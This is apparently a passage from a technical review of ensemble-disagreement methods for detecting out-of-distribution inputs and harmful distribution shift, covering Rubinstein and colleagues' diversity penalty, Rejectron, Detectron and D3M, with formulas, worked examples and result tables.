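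The most obvious drawback is that the ensemble no longer works as a classifier. An operator could classify with an ordinary output layer added to the same frozen network, which would take little extra computation. A harder problem is that this ensemble would fail the earlier accuracy check, so an operator who relied on that check would never discover that the detector worked.

The result also doesn't show that such an ensemble can detect objects from unknown classes, because every corrupted photograph belongs to a known class, and Rubinstein and colleagues don't report how well this ensemble detected iNaturalist or OpenImages. The result does refute the claim that high ID disagreement always ruins a detector.

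Diversity didn't always reduce accuracy. Another five-member SED ensemble, evaluated for classification, still had an in-distribution accuracy of 85.3%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of known classes, it classified 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 46.3% for the deep ensemble.

### Does detection ever get worse?

Rubinstein and colleagues also varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ and plotted the average PDS and the AUROC. Both rose with $\lambda$ and jumped somewhere between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$. The researchers report no fall in AUROC at higher values, so the sweep doesn't show the damage from excessive diversity that the argument implies. However, they give their range for $\lambda$ as 0 to 5, so they may not have tested values far above the jump.

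Detection performance seems likely to fall eventually, because the PDS, like the pairwise score, has a maximum (5 for five members) that ID images could also reach.

Detecting novel classes also seems to require less diversity than detecting corrupted images. The best ensemble for novel classes gave 1.36 labels per ID image, while the best for corrupted images gave 5.00. If more diversity always helped, the same ensemble should have been best at both. But the researchers also varied the learning rate and batch size, so the two ensembles may differ in more than $\lambda$.

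Applying the penalty to more pairs per batch had a similar effect. When the penalty covered all five members instead of a random two, the AUROC on mild corruption rose from 0.686 to 0.711, but it fell from 0.977 to 0.970 on iNaturalist and from 0.941 to 0.937 on OpenImages. These differences are small, and the results don't include repeated runs to show how much is due to chance.

Increasing the ensemble from five members to fifty lowered the AUROC on OpenImages to 0.878, possibly because one disagreeing member can raise the PDS, so false alarms may increase with ensemble size. Elsewhere in the paper, Rubinstein and colleagues report that larger ensembles improved detection of mild corruption, but in this comparison detection fell from 0.686 to 0.600.

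A more basic weakness of all these results is that Rubinstein and colleagues chose the ensembles in their main comparison by how well they detected the OOD test sets themselves. A user couldn't do this without having the future OOD inputs. The selection probably makes the results too optimistic, and leads as small as 0.002 could easily disappear without it. A fairer test would choose $\lambda$ on one group of OOD datasets and measure detection on another.

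The selection also makes the tradeoff between accuracy and detection hard to judge. The appendix lists an ID accuracy of 85.3% alongside AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.894 on corrupted images and 0.977 and 0.941 on novel classes. In the main results, the ensembles with those AUROCs have accuracies of 1.0% and 82.9%. The appendix therefore seems to combine the accuracy of one ensemble with the detection results of others, so it isn't good evidence that SED detects this well without losing accuracy.

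No revised version appears to have cleared this up. ML Anthology's page *Rubinstein, Alexander*, which catalogs conference and workshop papers, lists four works but not this paper.

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) puts the PDS to another use, shortening tests of AI models by keeping only the questions on which existing models disagree most. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test for language models, this cut the computation needed for evaluation by 99.3% and predicted a model's full score to within about one percentage point on average. Disagreement on ordinary test questions, which would cause false alarms in an OOD detector, is useful here because it identifies the informative questions. Scoring the questions with 100 randomly chosen models worked better than using all the available models, possibly because near-duplicate models diluted the disagreement.

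## Disagreement limited by agreement on the training data

Methods that use a diversity penalty have to tune its weight, which sets how much accuracy training gives up for more disagreement. Other methods require each new member to match the original classifier on the training data and, within that limit, train it to differ as much as possible on new, unlabeled inputs. If the member can still label many of those inputs differently, the training data don't determine how to classify them.

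### Rejectron step by step

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that this approach can work whatever distribution the new inputs come from. Their algorithm, Rejectron, is for problems with two classes. It takes $n$ labeled ID examples and $n$ unlabeled new inputs, and it produces a classifier that declines to label some inputs:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labeled examples.
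2. Search for a classifier $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on as many of the new inputs as possible, with a heavy penalty for any disagreement on the training examples.
3. If $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two differ. Then repeat the search on the new inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise, stop and use $h$ to label whatever is left.

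The search maximizes

$$s(c)=\frac{D_{\text{new}}(c)}{n}-(n+1)\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}(c)}{n},$$

where $D_{\text{new}}$ counts the disagreements on the remaining new inputs and $D_{\text{train}}$ those on the training examples. Disagreeing on all $n$ new inputs earns only 1, while a single disagreement on a training example costs $(n+1)/n$, which is slightly more. Since $h$ itself scores 0, the search never picks a classifier that differs from $h$ on even one training example.

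Suppose there are 100 new inputs and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. The first search finds a classifier that disagrees with $h$ on 30 of them, and the next finds one that disagrees on 12 of the remaining 70. The best classifier after that disagrees on only 3, so Rejectron stops, having rejected 42 inputs. Every round removes more than 5% of the new inputs, so there can be at most 20 rounds.

An ordinary training procedure can carry out the search using a dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training example, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each remaining new input with the opposite label. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the dataset has about a million examples.

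### A guarantee against both errors

Rejectron's guarantee limits two rates together. One is the share of ID inputs that it rejects, which is a false positive rate. The other is the share of new inputs that it accepts and labels wrongly. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{rejected}_{\text{ID}}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{wrong}_{\text{new}}\le2\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

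Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the chosen family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

This guarantee formalizes the requirement that members differ neither too little nor too much. If every $c$ were identical to $h$, Rejectron would reject no ID inputs but would keep all of $h$'s mistakes on the new inputs. If the classifiers differed everywhere, it would make no mistakes, but only because it would reject every input, including the ID ones.

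The limit on mistakes holds because the search can't stop while $h$ is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs that Rejectron has accepted so far. In that case, the true labeling rule agrees with $h$ on all the training examples and differs from it on the inputs $h$ gets wrong, so the rule's score is above $\varepsilon$. The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training example. Other ID inputs come from the same distribution, so it rarely rejects those either, provided the family of classifiers isn't too flexible.

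These guarantees require a lot of data. For $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, 10,000 examples of each kind only guarantee that Rejectron rejects at most 29% of ID inputs. With a million of each, the limits are 3.4% for rejections and 6.8% for mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families, no method can make the sum of the rejection and mistake rates shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

The proof also assumes that the training labels are correct, the true rule belongs to the family, training always finds the best classifier in the family, and the rule stays the same for the new inputs. If the best available classifier is wrong on 2% of both ID and new inputs, no method can guarantee that both rates are below 5%.

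Novel classes fall outside these assumptions, since no rule that chooses among airplanes, cats and trucks can label a dog correctly. The guarantee also doesn't ensure high power, because Rejectron may accept OOD inputs that $h$ labels correctly. Rejectron may also have to reject many new inputs if their distribution is far from the training one.

The formula gives no useful limit for deep networks. A network that can memorize random labels for the whole training set has a VC dimension of at least $n$, which makes $\varepsilon$ greater than 1.

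Goldwasser and colleagues ran an experiment with the simplest form of a related algorithm, in which one classifier learns to tell training inputs from new ones. The experiment therefore supports using unlabeled inputs more than using disagreement. The training data were eight lowercase letters. Half of the new inputs were also lowercase, and the other half were either capitals or thousands of near-copies of letters that the original classifier had mislabeled. In both cases, with a suitable threshold, the algorithm rejected few ID letters and made few mistakes. SelectiveNet, a method that learns from ID data alone when to decline, handled the capitals well but mislabeled the near-copies.

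### Detectron and its disagreement loss

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) adapted Rejectron to deep networks and to more than two classes in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Their method, Detectron, tests a whole batch of new inputs at once to find out whether the inputs have changed in a way that could make a deployed classifier less accurate, assuming the correct label for any given input hasn't changed.

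Some changes in the data are harmless. A network trained on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees was about equally accurate at every angle from −5 to 85 degrees, so a batch of digits rotated by 10 degrees shouldn't set off an alarm.

Each Detectron member starts as a copy of the deployed classifier $f$. On the labeled training data, it keeps the ordinary classification loss $\ell$. On a new input $x$, with $N$ classes, its loss is

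$$\tilde\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\ln p(c).$$

If there are five classes and $f$ labels the input "cat", this loss is lowest when the member gives "cat" a probability of 0% and each of the other four classes 25%. With two classes, it is the ordinary loss with the label flipped. Maximizing the ordinary loss for "cat" would also push the member away from that label, but that loss has no upper limit, which makes training unstable.

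Two members trained this way on the same input can make the same nearly uniform prediction, so their pairwise disagreement score could be close to 0. Detectron avoids the problem by comparing each member with $f$ instead of with the other members.

For a labeled training set $P$ and a batch of new inputs $Q$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|P|+|Q|}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell(x)\Big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{|Q|+1}.$$

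The weight $\lambda$ comes from a counting argument. Suppose each agreement on a training example earns 1 point and each disagreement on an input in the new batch $Q$ earns $\lambda$ points. For agreement on the training data to take priority, disagreeing on the entire batch must earn less than one extra agreement, so $\lambda|Q|$ must be less than 1. With ten new inputs, $\lambda$ is 1/11, and disagreeing on all ten earns 10/11 of a point.

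This gives the same priority as Rejectron's weight of $n+1$ but doesn't require copies of the training data. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, Rejectron's method would need about 2.5 billion examples.

The counting argument is only approximate for a real network, because the terms of the loss can be larger or smaller than 1. Suppose there are ten classes, and on each of ten new inputs a member still gives $f$'s label a probability of 99% and splits the rest evenly. Moving all ten predictions to the ideal ones lowers the weighted disagreement loss by about 4.2. Lowering the probability of the correct class on one training image from 99% to 10% raises the classification loss by only 2.3, so the total loss could still fall if the member made both changes. As a safeguard, Ginsberg and colleagues stop a member's training early if its accuracy on held-out ID data falls more than 5 percentage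 points below that of $f$.

Each later member focuses on the new inputs that all earlier members labeled the same way as $f$. Suppose the first member labels 4 of 10 new inputs differently from $f$. The second trains only on the other 6 and labels 3 of them differently, and the third trains on the last 3 and labels 1 differently. The batch's disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which at least one member differs from $f$, is then 80%. Detectron normally uses up to five members.

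### Calibration on held-out ID data

A disagreement rate of 80% is weak evidence of OOD inputs by itself, because a flexible network can also learn to disagree on ID inputs by memorizing them. To measure how much disagreement the same procedure produces without a distribution shift, Detectron trains another ensemble, with the same settings, to disagree on an equally large batch of held-out ID inputs.

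Ginsberg and colleagues repeat this 100 times with different ID batches and take the 95th percentile of the disagreement rates as the threshold. If the rate is at most 60% in 95 of the 100 runs, the threshold is 60%, so a new batch with a rate of 80% raises an alarm and one with a rate of 55% does not. About 5% of ID batches will exceed the threshold by chance, though with 100 runs the true false positive rate could easily differ from 5% by a couple of percentage points.

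Calibration needs no new inputs, so an operator can do it before deployment. The members are tested on the same inputs they trained on, which would normally make their disagreement look too high, but the calibration runs have the same bias. Holding out some new inputs for testing would avoid the bias and fit the paper's theorem better, but would leave even less data in batches as small as ten.

A second version of the test uses the entropy of the average prediction of $f$ and all the members. It checks whether these entropies are distributed differently in the new batch than in the calibration batches.

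### How often Detectron caught harmful shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three changes that made a classifier less accurate:

- CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, on which accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on images from a different hospital.
- The heart disease data came from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and the new data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUROC for telling sick patients from healthy ones fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

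The next table gives power, the share of shifted batches (not individual inputs) that the test flags, at a false positive rate of 5%. Each cell gives results for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The two-sample classifier is trained on half of the batch to tell ID inputs from new ones, then tested on the other half.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74% | 10 / 11 / 13% | 2 / 0 / 32% |
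| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68% | 14 / 26 / 82% | 13 / 32 / 64% |
| Two-sample classifier | 3 / 4 / 4% | 11 / 59 / 59% | 15 / 51 / 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 24 / 57 / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92% | 97 / 100 / 100% | 45 / 88 / 100% |

The difference is largest on Camelyon17, where an ordinary deep ensemble's disagreement flagged only 13% of 50-image batches and Detectron's flagged 96%. The ordinary members were evidently too alike on the other hospital's images, although the training data allowed much more disagreement. Detectron also had the advantage of training on the new batch. The two-sample classifier had this advantage too and was much weaker on small batches, but it trained on only half of each batch.

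The heart disease comparison with deep ensembles is less direct, because Detectron used decision trees there and the ensembles used neural networks. None of the three tests involved a harmless shift, so they don't show that Detectron would ignore one. They also didn't involve a novel class.

### What very flexible models do

A large network trained for long enough can learn to disagree with $f$ on every input in the batch, even if they are all ID. The disagreement rate then reaches 100% in the calibration runs as well, so no new batch can exceed the threshold. Too much disagreement on ID inputs normally causes false alarms, but with a calibrated threshold it instead reduces the test's power to detect OOD batches.

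Ginsberg and colleagues measured this with batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The gap between the two disagreement rates grew for about the first 50 training steps, then shrank as both rates approached 100%. This is clear evidence that the same ensemble can disagree too little early in training and too much later. Ten steps were enough to tell shifted batches from ID ones almost perfectly. As a rough guide, Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when members disagree with $f$ on about half of the ID inputs.

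The choice of model family has a similar effect. In a two-dimensional example, the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve, and new points fall in two groups, one near the training data and one far from it. Among classifiers that fit the training data, linear ones are too constrained to disagree on either group, quadratic ones can disagree only on the far group, and higher-degree polynomials can disagree on both. With a more flexible family, more shifts therefore count as harmful, including some on which the deployed classifier may be right.

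### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron has to keep the training data and train new members for every batch. A hospital may not be allowed to store patient records on the device that runs the classifier, and the device may be too slow for training. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) approaches the same detection problem with a model that generates network weights, and reports better results than the closest comparable baseline.

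Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both requirements in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), has three stages:

1. **Train.** The classifier has a Bayesian last layer, which gives a normal distribution for each class's raw number instead of a single value. The classifier's own label is the class with the highest average probability.
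2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a random batch of held-out ID inputs and draws 5,000 sets of labels for it from these distributions. It records the highest rate at which any set differs from the classifier's own labels, and repeats the procedure for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the calibration results.

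The last stage needs only the trained network and the stored calibration results. Classifiers drawn from the last layer were too alike and mostly agreed with the average prediction. Nguyen and colleagues made them disagree more by drawing each label at random according to its predicted probability. They can also raise a temperature setting to spread the probability more evenly.

Because D3M draws labels at random, in practice it tests whether the classifier has become less confident, whereas Detectron looks for another classifier that fits the training data and gives different answers. At the default temperature of 1, which most of the experiments used, the chance that a drawn label differs from the classifier's own is 1 minus the classifier's confidence. The draws for different inputs are independent, so the result depends only on the confidence values. If the classifier is 90% confident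 on each of ten inputs, the largest number of differences in 5,000 draws of all ten labels will usually be 5 or 6. At 70% confidence, it will usually be 8 or 9.

### D3M's guarantees and results

The guarantees apply to an idealized version with two classes. It finds the classifier that disagrees most among all those with low enough error on ID data. If a shift doesn't make this disagreement more likely, the false positive rate stays close to the chosen level, given enough training data. If the greatest possible disagreement is higher on the new inputs than on ID ones, a large enough batch gives high power.

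The test fails if the candidates can already disagree as much on ID inputs as on the new ones. Its power then stays close to the permitted false positive rate, however large the batch. An accurate classifier makes this less likely, because accuracy limits disagreement on ID inputs. The practical version has weaker support, because the labels it draws need not come from classifiers that meet the accuracy requirement.

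The table gives D3M's power on the three shifts that Detectron faced, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Inputs per batch | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 | 38% ± 19 |
| 20 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 | 25% ± 28 |
| 50 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 | 69% ± 33 |
| 100 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 | 93% ± 10 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 |

These figures look similar to Detectron's, but D3M was allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron results that Nguyen and colleagues print beside them match those reported for Detectron at 5%. They also left out every run in which D3M's false positive rate on held-out ID data exceeded 10%, and kept going until ten runs met the limit. A hospital could make the same check before deployment, but it couldn't choose D3M's settings as they did, based partly on how well D3M detected the shifts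 in question.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than other methods and sensitive to its settings. The noise shows in the heart disease results, where average power is lower for batches of 20 than for batches of 10. If the temperature is too high, D3M can flag every batch, including ID ones.

Another test of D3M used the records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, where the task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Detectron's experiments included no such test of a harmless shift. A second model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and was then applied to groups with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

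### A batch and a single input

A batch test can combine many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose members disagree with the deployed classifier on 20% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs. Disagreement would then be a poor detector for single inputs, with an AUROC of 0.6. But if an alarm were raised at 16 or more disagreements in a batch of 50, it would flag about 90% of entirely OOD batches and about 3% of ID batches. Detectron's nearly perfect separation of batches therefore doesn't mean that it can recognize a single OOD image.

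An alarm also doesn't identify the inputs that caused it. If Detectron's members disagree on half of the ID inputs, as its developers suggest, flagging every disputed input would wrongly flag half of them.

Some inputs can also be OOD without triggering an alarm. If 5 of the 50 inputs in the example were OOD and the members disagreed on all 5, the expected number of disagreements would be 14, still below the threshold of 16. A hospital looking for one patient with a new disease therefore needs a score for each X-ray.

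The members' labels do give some information about single inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Ginsberg and colleagues found that as more members removed the images they disputed, the deployed classifier became more accurate on the remaining images. The classifier was therefore more likely to have mislabeled the images that the first members disputed, and an operator who receives an alarm could look at those first.

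A batch can also reveal a problem that no single input shows. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from patients with COVID-19, each of which might look normal to a system trained on scans from before 2019. But many such scans close together in a region with few training examples would be suspicious.
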